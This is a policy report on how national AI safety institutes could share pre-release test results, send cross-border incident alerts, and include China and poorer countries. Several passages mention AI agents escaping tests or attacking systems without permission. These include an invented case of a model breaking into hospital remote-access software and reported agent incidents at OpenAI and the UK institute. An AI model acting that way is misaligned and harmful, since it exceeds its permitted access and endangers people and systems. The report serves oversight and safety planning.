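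Combining a legal minimum with voluntary access would keep most of the advantages of both legal requirements and voluntary agreements. The law could require every frontier developer to accept a managed test for a few severe dangers before releasing a model or using it heavily inside the company. It should let someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. Companies and evaluators could keep negotiating deeper access to reasoning, training records and staff, where trust helps most.

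The main difficulty is who would pass such a law. Britain and the EU can make testing a condition of selling a model in their markets, and most developers would probably accept that to keep their customers. But that condition wouldn't cover a model that an American company never sells. The United States could require access to such a model, but so far it has chosen voluntary commitments.

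## What should institutes tell one another, and what should they hold back?

An institute that tests an unreleased model learns things that other governments want to know and that the developer would mostly prefer to keep private. When the members launched the Network in 2024, they committed to share research findings, test results and technical tools with each other "as appropriate", according to Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). They have not published a rule for deciding what is appropriate.

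### What sharing buys

Sharing results saves institutes from repeating each other's work. If all ten members ran the basic hacking test from the third joint exercise on the same two models, they could use about 60 billion tokens. Two institutes could run the test and check each other's results using 12 billion. Thurnherr warns against cutting duplication too far, because several institutes should examine important results in a field this young.

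Only some members can test models before release. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the other members could stay well informed if these institutes shared some of their results. Newer institutes would also benefit if others shared their testing software and advice on how they built up their staff.

If institutes see the same evidence, they are more likely to agree on how serious a danger is. Companies would then face fewer conflicting demands, and Thurnherr expects they would have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Governments could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

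Early warning is probably the greatest benefit, especially for a country whose own institute could not have found the problem.

### What can go wrong

Companies may stop cooperating if institutes share their test results. The UK institute depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, so a developer that found its results had been shared with nine other countries could refuse access to its next model.

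Each extra reader also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who sees a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If five people at each of two institutes see it, the chance of at least one leak is:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ = about 10%*

If five people at each of the other nine institutes see it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36%.

A leak could help a commercial competitor, a rival state or a criminal. Leaked test methods are especially dangerous, because evaluators testing whether a model can plan an attack have to work out how to make it do so. Thurnherr points out that even a result shared without the method can help them see which lines of research are promising.

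A leak can also spoil an institute's test questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on how outsiders evaluate companies' private models, argues that evaluators need to protect their own information as well as the companies', and that current methods do this poorly.

### "No brainers", a "gray area" and high trust

Thurnherr proposes that before the British and American institutes share anything with the Network, they ask whether it includes sensitive or proprietary information and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

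If both answers are no and sharing would do some good, institutes should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one at a time.

| Class | Thurnherr's examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons from running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Share with all members |
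| "Gray area" | Early research; forecasts; detailed test methods; results on models that are already on sale | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Results on unreleased models; access to those models; weights and other company secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep from the Network, but perhaps share with an ally |

The advice on "no brainers" has held up well. The AI Security Institute published more of the code behind its evaluations in June 2026, and the Network finished its first guidance a month later. Incident definitions have moved more slowly, even though agreeing on them would reveal no secrets. In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies still only recognised "the value" of aligning how they classify incidents (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

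The rest of the scheme is very cautious. Each question can have three answers (no, unclear or yes), which makes nine combinations. One leads to sharing by default, three to a case-by-case decision and five to withholding.

Neither question covers the harm that withholding a finding can do to the people who are not told. The more dangerous a finding is, the more strictly Thurnherr's rule withholds it from most of the countries that have to prepare for it. For example, a test result showing that an unreleased model can shut down a hospital's computers would go in the same class as the model's weights. Other governments need the result to protect their hospitals, but they don't need the weights.

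The scheme also relies too much on the release date. A result moves from "high trust" to the "gray area" when the model is released. A model used only inside the developer's company has no release date, so the result could stay secret indefinitely.

Many results on released models don't belong in the "gray area." Thurnherr puts them there partly because sharing them could upset developers. But any customer can test a released model and publish the score, so the developer has little claim to secrecy unless the institute had special access or its report explains how to carry out an attack.

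Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and that institutes would need to revise them often. For example, keeping developers happy would matter less if governments gained the power to compel access.

### The Canadian case for openness

In July 2026 the Canadian institute took the opposite starting point. Evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default and withhold only what would be dangerous or would spoil the test, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

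At a minimum, institutes should explain what the test was for and how it worked, identify the model and its settings, disclose any ties to the developer, and report how uncertain the result is.

The Canadian institute would withhold three things:

- Dangerous test material, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps publish harmless examples.
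- Successful attacks on a model's safeguards, which would give criminals a set of instructions.
- A large share of the questions in any test, to keep them out of training data. A small reserve is not enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those.

Hidden questions also help expose contamination. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 60% on equally hard hidden ones, the published ones were probably in its training data.

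The Canadian institute distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. It counts the Network's members among the trusted bodies that could use a secure channel to receive methods for getting round safeguards. Thurnherr was less sure about sharing detailed methods, even with these bodies. The Canadian position makes more sense for attacks that already work on a public model, because other institutes can use them to test whether the developer's fixes work.

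But the Canadian paper is mainly about protecting the test. It offers little guidance to an institute when a developer considers a result a trade secret or the institute's government wants to classify it. It also doesn't specify how long secrecy should last or what a trusted recipient may do with the information.

### A working scheme

Institutes could share much more if they classified the parts of a test separately. Testing an unreleased model produces a finding, transcripts and a method, and may draw on secret questions and details of the model. Other governments may need only the finding.

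Four classes would probably be enough. The time limits here are suggestions.

| Class | What belongs in it | Who may see it | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Standards, software, incident definitions, most results on released models | Anyone | Immediately |
| Members | Warnings without attack details, early research, lessons from incidents | Named staff at all ten institutes | After six months |
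| Restricted | Results on unreleased models, ways round safeguards | Named staff at institutes the supplier approves | Results: at release or after 90 days, whichever is sooner. Attack methods: once developers have fixed the weakness |
| Sealed | Weights, training methods, dangerous test questions | The owner, and others only under managed access | No automatic end, but a yearly review |

**Originator control** would apply to restricted information, so a recipient could pass it on only with the supplier's consent. If the British institute shared a result with the Canadian one, the Canadian institute could not share it with the Japanese one without the British institute's consent. Suppliers are more willing to share information when they know who will receive it.

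The rule can also give a supplier too much power, as when governments stopped the IAEA from showing Iran some of the evidence against it. Similarly, a developer could claim to be the originator of everything an institute learns from testing its model. The developer should control only the details it supplied, such as how it trained the model, while the institute should control the test results because it ran the test.

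Secrecy needs time limits because officials can get into trouble for releasing a secret too early but rarely for keeping it too long. When a limit expires, the information should become open unless the supplier has given a written reason for an extension. One extension of 90 days should be enough for a result.

A log would record who opened each restricted document and when. It would help investigators trace a leak and show whether a warning had gone unread. The Network would have to protect the log, since it reveals what each government is worried about.

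The Network should have a penalty for leaks, but it cannot fine anyone. It could instead stop sending restricted information to the responsible institute for a year and leave national authorities to deal with individuals. An institute that reports its own leak within a day should get a much shorter suspension, or staff will be tempted to hide mistakes. The penalty would work badly against a member that supplies most of the information, because that member would lose little and might stop supplying the others.

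Pairs of countries have begun to build parts of such a system. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to improve how they share information about AI, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain and Canada are also considering staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

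Using intelligence channels is sensible because they are already secure and the people at each end know each other. Adan and colleagues suggested that institutes might share methods for testing national security risks only where their governments already share intelligence. But only four of the Network's ten members belong to Five Eyes. If Five Eyes became the only route for serious findings, France, Japan and South Korea might learn of a danger no earlier than the public. Any member that meets an agreed security standard should be eligible for restricted information, though each supplier would still choose whom to tell.

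### An invented case

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* described American officials' growing alarm at the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. The following case is invented, but it involves a familiar danger.

An institute is testing a model that a company plans to release in six weeks. In 14 of 40 attempts, the model uses a previously unknown flaw to break into a remote-access program that thousands of hospitals use. No earlier model has done this.

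The institute tells the company the same day. On day 1 it gives the maker of the remote-access program the details of the flaw, without naming the AI model that found it. It then tells two trusted institutes, and one of them repeats the test on the company's machines. This time the model succeeds in 11 of 40 attempts. The difference could easily be due to chance, and both institutes conclude that the ability is real.

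| Day | The company learns | Two trusted institutes learn | All members learn | The public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The full result, with transcripts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Who else has been told | The result, the model's name and the method | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 | The result of the repeat test | The result of the repeat test | That an unreleased model can carry out this kind of attack, how sure the testers are and how to prepare | Nothing |
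| 42, the release date | The result of a retest with new safeguards | The result of the retest | The model's name and all the scores | What the institutes tested and found, and what the company changed |

If the company postpones the release or uses the model only internally, the finding still becomes public on day 90 unless the company has obtained the one extension. The prompts that produced the attack stay restricted until the new safeguards reliably block them.

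The plan could fail if the company disputes the result and asks everyone to wait until it finishes its own investigation. The timetable should therefore run from the day of the finding, whether or not the company accepts the result.

One of the trusted governments might want to keep the flaw secret so that its own spies could use it. This risk is serious when evaluation institutes work closely with intelligence agencies, and it is the main reason to tell the software maker before any other government.

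Leaving out the company's name on day 10 may protect it very little. So few companies build frontier models that members could probably guess which one it was, and the company should assume they will.

The warning to all members might also be too vague to use. A hospital wouldn't know what to do if told to "prepare for attacks on remote-access software", but a detailed description could help an attacker. The best solution is for the software maker to release a patch, which members can urge hospitals to install without mentioning AI.

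Finally, a competitor might release a model with the same ability on day 20. Secrecy would then protect hardly anyone, so the institute should send an urgent alert immediately.

### The 1986 nuclear alert system

The ten-day wait in the invented case is far too long when harm is already under way. Nuclear regulators learned this from Chernobyl. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours when the reactor exploded in April 1986, and it admitted the accident only after Swedish monitoring equipment had detected the fallout.

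Five months later, governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). It came into force a month after that because it needed the consent of only three countries, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented on the first day.

A country must give notice if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. It can't wait for proof that anyone abroad has been harmed. The government has this duty even when a private company runs the plant.

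The government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" send what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather and any protective measures, and update that information as the emergency develops. The IAEA passes the first notice to all its members and supplies the details on request. Every participating country must have a contact point available at all times.

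After the first notice, a government can supply further details in confidence, which limits how others may use them. This exception doesn't cover the first notice, so an argument about secrecy should not delay the warning. A notification system for AI should work the same way.

But the convention provides no penalty for a government that stays silent. Its list of activities also leaves out nuclear weapons, so a country may report an accident with a weapon but doesn't have to.

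### What should trigger an AI alert?

An AI alert could use a similar test. A government or institute would have to send one when an event involving an AI system has seriously harmed people or computer systems in another country, or may soon do so. Four kinds of event would normally qualify:

- An AI agent is acting against real people or systems without permission, and its operator has not confirmed that it has stopped.
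- Someone has stolen the weights of a frontier model.
- A model already in use turns out to have a severely dangerous ability that its safeguards do not block.
- A government is about to take emergency measures at home because of an AI system.

The fourth trigger comes from the European system for radiation emergencies, in which a country must notify the others when it intends to take measures to protect its own population. This trigger is harder to evade than one based on an accident's severity, because a government that is warning its own hospitals can't plausibly claim it has nothing to report.

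The UK institute's incident in July 2026 would have been a borderline case. AISI contained its agents within about an hour of discovering the problem and published an account a week later. The immediate danger was over before most foreign officials could have read an alert. But other institutes might have been running the same models in similar tests and would have had good reason to check them that day.

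The European radiation system also allows voluntary messages about smaller events. An alert system for AI incidents could use a second type of message for near misses and incidents that are already over, perhaps with a three-day deadline. If institutes sent all of these as urgent alerts, recipients would soon stop treating the alerts as urgent.

The government of the country where the developer or tester is based should be mainly responsible for sending an alert, as under the nuclear convention. But it can pass on only what it knows, so it needs a law that makes companies report to it within hours. Britain has not settled what that law should contain. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister whether existing reporting requirements were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).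 The following month the Cabinet Office was still examining how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. It warned that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to.

Any institute that discovers a qualifying event should also be free to send the alert itself. Otherwise a government that was slow, or embarrassed about a national champion, could block the warning. The sender should not need consent from the developer or whoever supplied the information, but the alert should contain only what others need to protect themselves. Some alerts will be wrong, so the sender should correct them quickly and face no penalty for an honest mistake.

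A failure to report an AI incident will be harder to detect than the silence after Chernobyl. Fallout drifts across borders and its isotopes can show that it came from a reactor, but an attack by an AI agent may look like any other hack. Company employees may be the only people who know the cause. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could prove essential to an alert system.

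The declaration's promises on alerts themselves are weaker. Its signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" but commit only to exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Of the Network's members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan are on the published list of governments. The French group CeSIA complained that the initiative lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). In September, the United States and China announced a separate channel for AI incidents.

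### When a contract forbids sharing

One objection to sharing results is that institutes may have promised developers not to. An institute that shared a result in breach of contract could lose its access and might face legal action. Adan and colleagues also warned that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they knew the results would be shared more widely.

Existing contracts are an obstacle to sharing, but frontier developers release new models every few months, so institutes have frequent chances to renegotiate. Before testing each model, they could ask the developer for consent to share the results, since a company that has just received a bad result has good reason to refuse.

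Some developers have already accepted the principle. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a research partnership with the UK institute that includes joint reports and publications. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format. But joint reports give the company a say in the text, and a developer could call almost any bad result sensitive. A contract needs to be more precise. It could provide that:

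- the institute may send its findings to named institutes within two days
- the company may remove only details in categories listed in advance, such as training methods
- an urgent alert needs no further consent
- secrecy about the finding ends at release or after 90 days, with at most one extension.

Developers may worry most about sharing with the EU AI Office, which could use a British result to open an investigation. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, identifies differences in legal mandates as an obstacle to sharing. The contract could let the AI Office use the result to warn people, but require it to obtain its own evidence under the AI Act before imposing a fine. Some officials in Brussels would dislike this restriction, but without it they might not receive the result at all.

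Members would need to adopt the same clauses together. If Britain insisted on the right to share and Japan did not, a developer could take its model to Japan.

A company's consent does not override a government's secrecy rules. An institute that used classified questions may be unable to send the transcripts abroad, even if its contract with the company allows it. Each government should therefore name an official who can approve a short warning at any hour, including on holidays.

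## Who should belong, and can the United States and China both take part?

A network of ten members can keep secrets more easily than one of a hundred, but its members have authority over only part of the world's AI. The Network does not include China, home to most of the frontier developers outside the United States, or India, which hosted the global AI summit in February 2026. The United States and China could probably take part together in some of its work, such as accident alerts and common definitions. They are very unlikely to show each other results on unreleased models, because each would expect the other to use the results to catch up.

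### A trusted club or a wide membership

Before the Network's first meeting, Adan and colleagues set out the arguments for and against adding members. New members may have less expertise and weaker computer security, and a larger group may settle for the least that everyone will accept. Existing members may also be reluctant to work with a country they see as a rival.

A larger membership by itself makes agreement harder. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of refusing any given document, independently of the others. With ten members, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 195, the size of the IPCC, it is about 98%. IPCC delegates reach agreement by bargaining over the wording, but that would take too long for a warning about a new model.

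One argument for a wide membership is that no country is immune to an AI-run cyberattack. More members would also make it easier to keep national standards consistent, and would bring in money, staff and people who notice dangers that the founders overlook. *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the Network must grow. It also argues that states will never fully agree on what "safety" means, and that China defines the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty and social stability. But scientists from rival states can still work together. Contributors from 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, helped with the first international scientific report on advanced AI.

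That report reviewed research, so participants did not have to share secrets. It is good evidence for a wide membership in work that is already public, but weak evidence for one in confidential testing. The Network aims to do both kinds of work with a single list of members.

A club also has trouble convincing outsiders. In 2025 the US centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were less secure than American ones. The Chinese government could easily dismiss this as a competitor's verdict. Dismissing it would be harder if a Chinese institute had repeated the test and got the same result.

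### China's institutions and its own proposal

In 2024 China had no official national institute, but Adan and colleagues identified several bodies that did similar work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, tests models on its own platform. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab built a widely used evaluation platform and a set of tests that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. An institute at Tsinghua University studies international AI governance, and its leaders have repeatedly expressed concern about extreme risks.

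In February 2025 several leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Because it is an association of existing bodies, it can represent China at a meeting more easily than it can run a test or get a developer to hand over a model. CAICT is more like a testing institute, but its closer ties to the government would worry the United States. Another possible partner is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose head, Zeng Yi, co-led the World Internet Conference report. The Network would therefore have to decide whether it wanted a Chinese partner for diplomacy, testing or science, and might need a different one for each.

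The Chinese government would prefer a different body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization it proposed in July 2025, and it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) make a similar case in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. They argue that no country can contain the risks of AI with its own rules, and devote a chapter to giving all countries equal access to AI and a fair say in governing it.

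This appeals to countries that were not invited to join the Network. It also suits China, which would help write the rules of a new organisation instead of accepting rules written by the United States and its allies.

China has had little contact with the Network. Britain invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings at its 2023 AI summit. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement that led to the Network. Before the San Francisco meeting, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, hinted that she might invite Chinese scientists.

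### What Washington wants

The current US government describes the Network partly as a way to compete. In February 2026, NIST said that the US centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values", and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Most governments pursue their interests in international bodies, as the votes on growth drugs at Codex showed, but a measurement agency that says so openly makes it easier for China to call the Network a bloc.

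The United States could also penalize other members for admitting China. Britain, the Network's coordinator, would take a serious risk if it invited a Chinese institute against Washington's wishes, since its own institute has already lost 17 days of access to new American models because of a White House request.

American officials want to talk to China, but mostly without the other nine members, and they also want to stay ahead. After the November summit, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American labs' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. That same week, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas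 data centres.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The first official US-China talks on AI, in May 2024, produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from groups such as terrorists and criminals, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between governments.

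Officials held a first round in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and this time both governments put something in writing. China's list of results, printed in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has eight items. The seventh sets up a regular AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". (The eighth is about two pandas for Atlanta's zoo.)

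The White House published almost the same sentences. It also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

Neither text explains which incidents count. Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

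The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions", but later in the interview he limited this to "major" operations, which would leave out a great deal. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

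| What they agreed | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A regular AI dialogue | Both governments' written statements, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements, September |
| A protocol to keep models from non-state groups | Bessent's remarks, May |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, November |
| AI "always under human control" | China's account, November |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November; in no written statement, according to Voice of America |

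The written part is small, but it gives officials a reason to keep meeting after the presidents' meeting ends. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to stabilize relations, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government's passage on AI mentions testing models or the Network.

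### The copying dispute

About two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a company might send a leading American model millions of questions, then train its own model to give similar answers. The Next Web reported the accusation in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

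Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Many developers do use it, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so a company that did this on a large scale would break its contract. An American official told Reuters, for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

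The dispute matters for the Network because evaluators' transcripts are also model outputs. The basic hacking test in the third joint exercise could involve up to about three billion tokens for each model. If the model were unreleased and the transcripts included its reasoning, a competitor could learn a lot from them, whereas a score alone, such as 52%, would give it almost nothing to train on.

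Institutes could therefore share their scores with a rival but withhold the transcripts. The rival could not check the grading, so it would have to trust the scores. Developers would also object if a score revealed how far ahead they were.

### What rivals could share at little risk

Institutes can avoid this problem by testing models that anyone can download, as the Network did in its first joint exercise. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published the weights of major models. American and Chinese institutes could each run the same tests at home on one American and one Chinese model, then exchange full transcripts without revealing anything new. Chinese experts could help grade the Mandarin responses, which automated graders often misjudge.

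Definitions are even safer to share, and the new incident channel depends on them. If an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese website during a test but does no damage, officials should know beforehand whether that requires a message.

Rivals would also gain from sharing lessons on running tests safely. If an institute in Shanghai repeated the British institute's mistakes of July 2026, its agents could harm people in London. A rival learns little about a model's abilities from advice to monitor agents live and check that each puzzle has a solution. Jeffrey Ding found that simple safety practices like these were easier to share in the nuclear case.

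Accident alerts would probably be the most valuable. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and started shutting down computers in Chinese hospitals, China would see an attack coming from American machines and might reasonably assume that the American government had ordered it. A call within the hour could prevent retaliation.

A government could order an attack and then use the channel to call it an accident, so an apology alone would not be very convincing. The alert should include details that the other side can check and use, such as the internet addresses the agent is using and how to block it. If a government kept having "accidents", others would also soon stop assuming they were unintentional.

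Other warnings are harder to send to a rival. If someone steals the weights of an American model, American officials may suspect China, and an alert would reveal to the thief that they had noticed the theft. A warning that a new model can find flaws in banking software could help the rival's hackers exploit those flaws before the banks fix them. In these cases, an institute could warn its allies first and tell the rival once a fix is available, unless the danger to civilians was immediate.

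Rivals should not exchange dangerous test questions, working attacks on safeguards, results on unreleased models or the best methods of capability elicitation. Adan and colleagues note that elicitation methods could help a recipient build more capable systems. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's secret nuclear plants, but they had first decided to end their competition, and the United States and China have not decided to end theirs.

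### Graded membership

Members do not all need the same rights if only some work is safe to share. Adan and colleagues proposed three grades of membership. Core members, with established institutes and strong computer security, would vote and see everything the Network shares. Associates would join working groups and see selected material but have no vote. Observers, including companies and universities, would contribute to particular projects. China could be an associate, or individual Chinese institutions could be observers.

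The plan would let the Network work with China without showing it any secrets. But China might refuse a seat with no vote. China chairs the Codex committees on food additives and pesticide residues, and has the same legal status as the United States under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An invitation to become an associate could confirm its suspicion that the Network is an American club, and make its own proposed organisation more attractive.

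A better version would give every participating government an equal vote on the work it takes part in.

| | Full members | Method members | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Institutes that meet a security standard, can monitor tests live and contribute results | Any government with a body that can take part in tests | Universities, companies, civil society groups, international bodies |
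| Work they join | Everything | Definitions, guidance, test safety, joint tests of open models | Particular projects, by invitation |
| What they receive | Members' warnings, and restricted results if the supplier agrees | Published methods, transcripts from open models, urgent alerts | Material for their project |
| What they vote on | Everything | Definitions and methods | Nothing |

Every applicant should have to meet the same security standard, and an outside team should check that it does. A Chinese institute could then qualify as a full member, though it would still see very little restricted material because originator control lets each supplier choose who receives its results. Existing members might still refuse it full membership, since full members also get early warnings that are not urgent enough to send to everyone. They could offer China only method membership at first and say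 openly that this was a political decision.

The United States could reasonably object to giving China a vote on methods, because China's definition of AI safety includes social stability and its delegates might press for tests of whether a model criticises the government. The Network could limit its common tests to dangers that every participant recognises, such as help with hacking or nerve agents, and let each country test for anything else on its own. NIST might also fear that Chinese officials would use the meetings to weaken a standard. That is a real drawback, but the United States could still use a stricter standard at home.

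Companies should be observers at most. They know more than anyone about how their models work, but a developer should not vote on how institutes test its products.

Adan and colleagues also suggested trying out new partners in projects with a fixed end date, so that a failed partnership would end with the project. This is probably the best way to begin with China. A six-month project to define AI incidents would need no access to models and would fill a gap in the channel that both presidents have endorsed. If the United States refuses to join a working group with Chinese officials, scientists from both countries could draft the definitions, and each government could decide whether to adopt them.

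### Who signed the Paris Call

Even a weak commitment may not attract the most powerful countries. France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Google and Meta did not sign either, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies when the call was announced, while the Paris Declaration, the version published by the Dutch government, lists nine of each.

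The call supports outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Even so, only four of the Network's ten members signed it.

The text commits signatories to so little that its content can't easily explain why the United States and China stayed away. They may have preferred to deal with each other directly, as they had in September. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, which suggests that American developers will sometimes join an international commitment that their government has not joined. That could help the Network gain access, provided the White House does not object.

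### Countries without frontier developers

Kenya is the Network's only African member, and Latin America and South Asia have none. Kenya has no frontier developer, but its experts marked Swahili responses and wrote fraud tasks for the joint exercises, using knowledge that the other members lacked. A tester in London might never think to check whether an agent will help someone steal through a mobile payment service, which many Kenyans use every day.

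But Kenya apparently did not run the models itself, so although it could judge the answers it received, it could not check whether a faulty prompt or a misnamed file had affected them. So far its membership has meant taking part in the meetings and playing a useful role in tests that other countries controlled.

Computing may be the cheapest part of the problem. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the three billion tokens needed to repeat the basic hacking test on one model would cost $15,000. The Network could pay this for Kenya, and it is less than many institutes spend on a trip to a summit. Kenya would also need two or three engineers who could set up the test and find out why a score looked wrong. They could train for a year at the Singaporean or British institute, but an AI company might then hire them away, so the Network should help pay their salaries at home for several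 years. Codex similarly moved from paying for delegates' travel to supporting longer national projects.

Language testing needs separate funding. In the second exercise, each of the two models answered up to 699 prompts per language. If a native speaker took five minutes over each answer, marking both models would take up to about 117 hours, or three weeks' work. Adding a second marker would show how often people disagree, but would double the hours. This is affordable for most languages and much better than relying on an automated grader alone. The Network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member, so India would be an obvious country to invite.

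Not every country needs its own institute. Adan and colleagues mention regional institutes as a way to represent many countries without wasteful duplication. An East African institute could let its members share engineers and computers, and Kenya would be a natural host. The members would need to agree on how to cast their shared vote, or the host would end up deciding it for them.

Poorer members should also help choose what the Network tests. If the agenda covers only the dangers that worry the United States and Britain, Kenya will have little reason to assign its scarce engineers to the work. China is already offering developing countries a larger say in AI governance, and they will compare that offer with what Kenya has received from the Network.

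## How should the network be organised, funded and kept independent?

The Network's structure should depend on what governments want it to do. It could test models, assess the published evidence, or set standards for developers and evaluators. Different bodies do these three jobs now, and there are good reasons to keep them separate.

Separate organisations should do the testing, assessment and standard-setting, because each job has different requirements. Testers need companies' cooperation and have to keep the companies' secrets. Assessors have to cite evidence that anyone can check, and they need authors from many countries if many countries are to believe them. A standards body needs the consent of those who will use its standards. If one organisation did all three jobs, its assessors would have to judge tests run by their own colleagues. For a similar reason, Codex separates its scientists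 from the governments that set limits.

The main argument for a single body is that few people have the necessary expertise. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, chairs one of the two main international assessments of AI and co-chairs the other. But separate bodies can borrow each other's experts without sharing a budget or a director.

### Who does each job now

The members' institutes do the testing, and two groups of scientists assess the evidence. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Britain's 2023 summit to review research on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio chairs the report, and Adan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the UK institute was leading the work. The other group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which covers a wider range of subjects, including AI's benefits.

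The best-established group writing AI standards is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies made up of national delegations. Delegations have equal votes, and the standards are voluntary unless a law refers to them (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). The committee usually revises a standard only every five years, and most of its standards are behind a paywall.

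The institutes could draft test methods, try them out in joint exercises and pass the ones that work to ISO. Fort suggests that different groups of countries work on different standards. The United States and China might agree on how to respond to incidents, while like-minded countries set safety thresholds for frontier models. Adan and colleagues would keep the Network out of deciding how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values. They have the better argument, since an institute that helps choose the threshold will find it harder to convince anyone that its test results are neutral.

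### The UN panel's first year

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote in August. It provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on non-military AI, publish one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter briefs.

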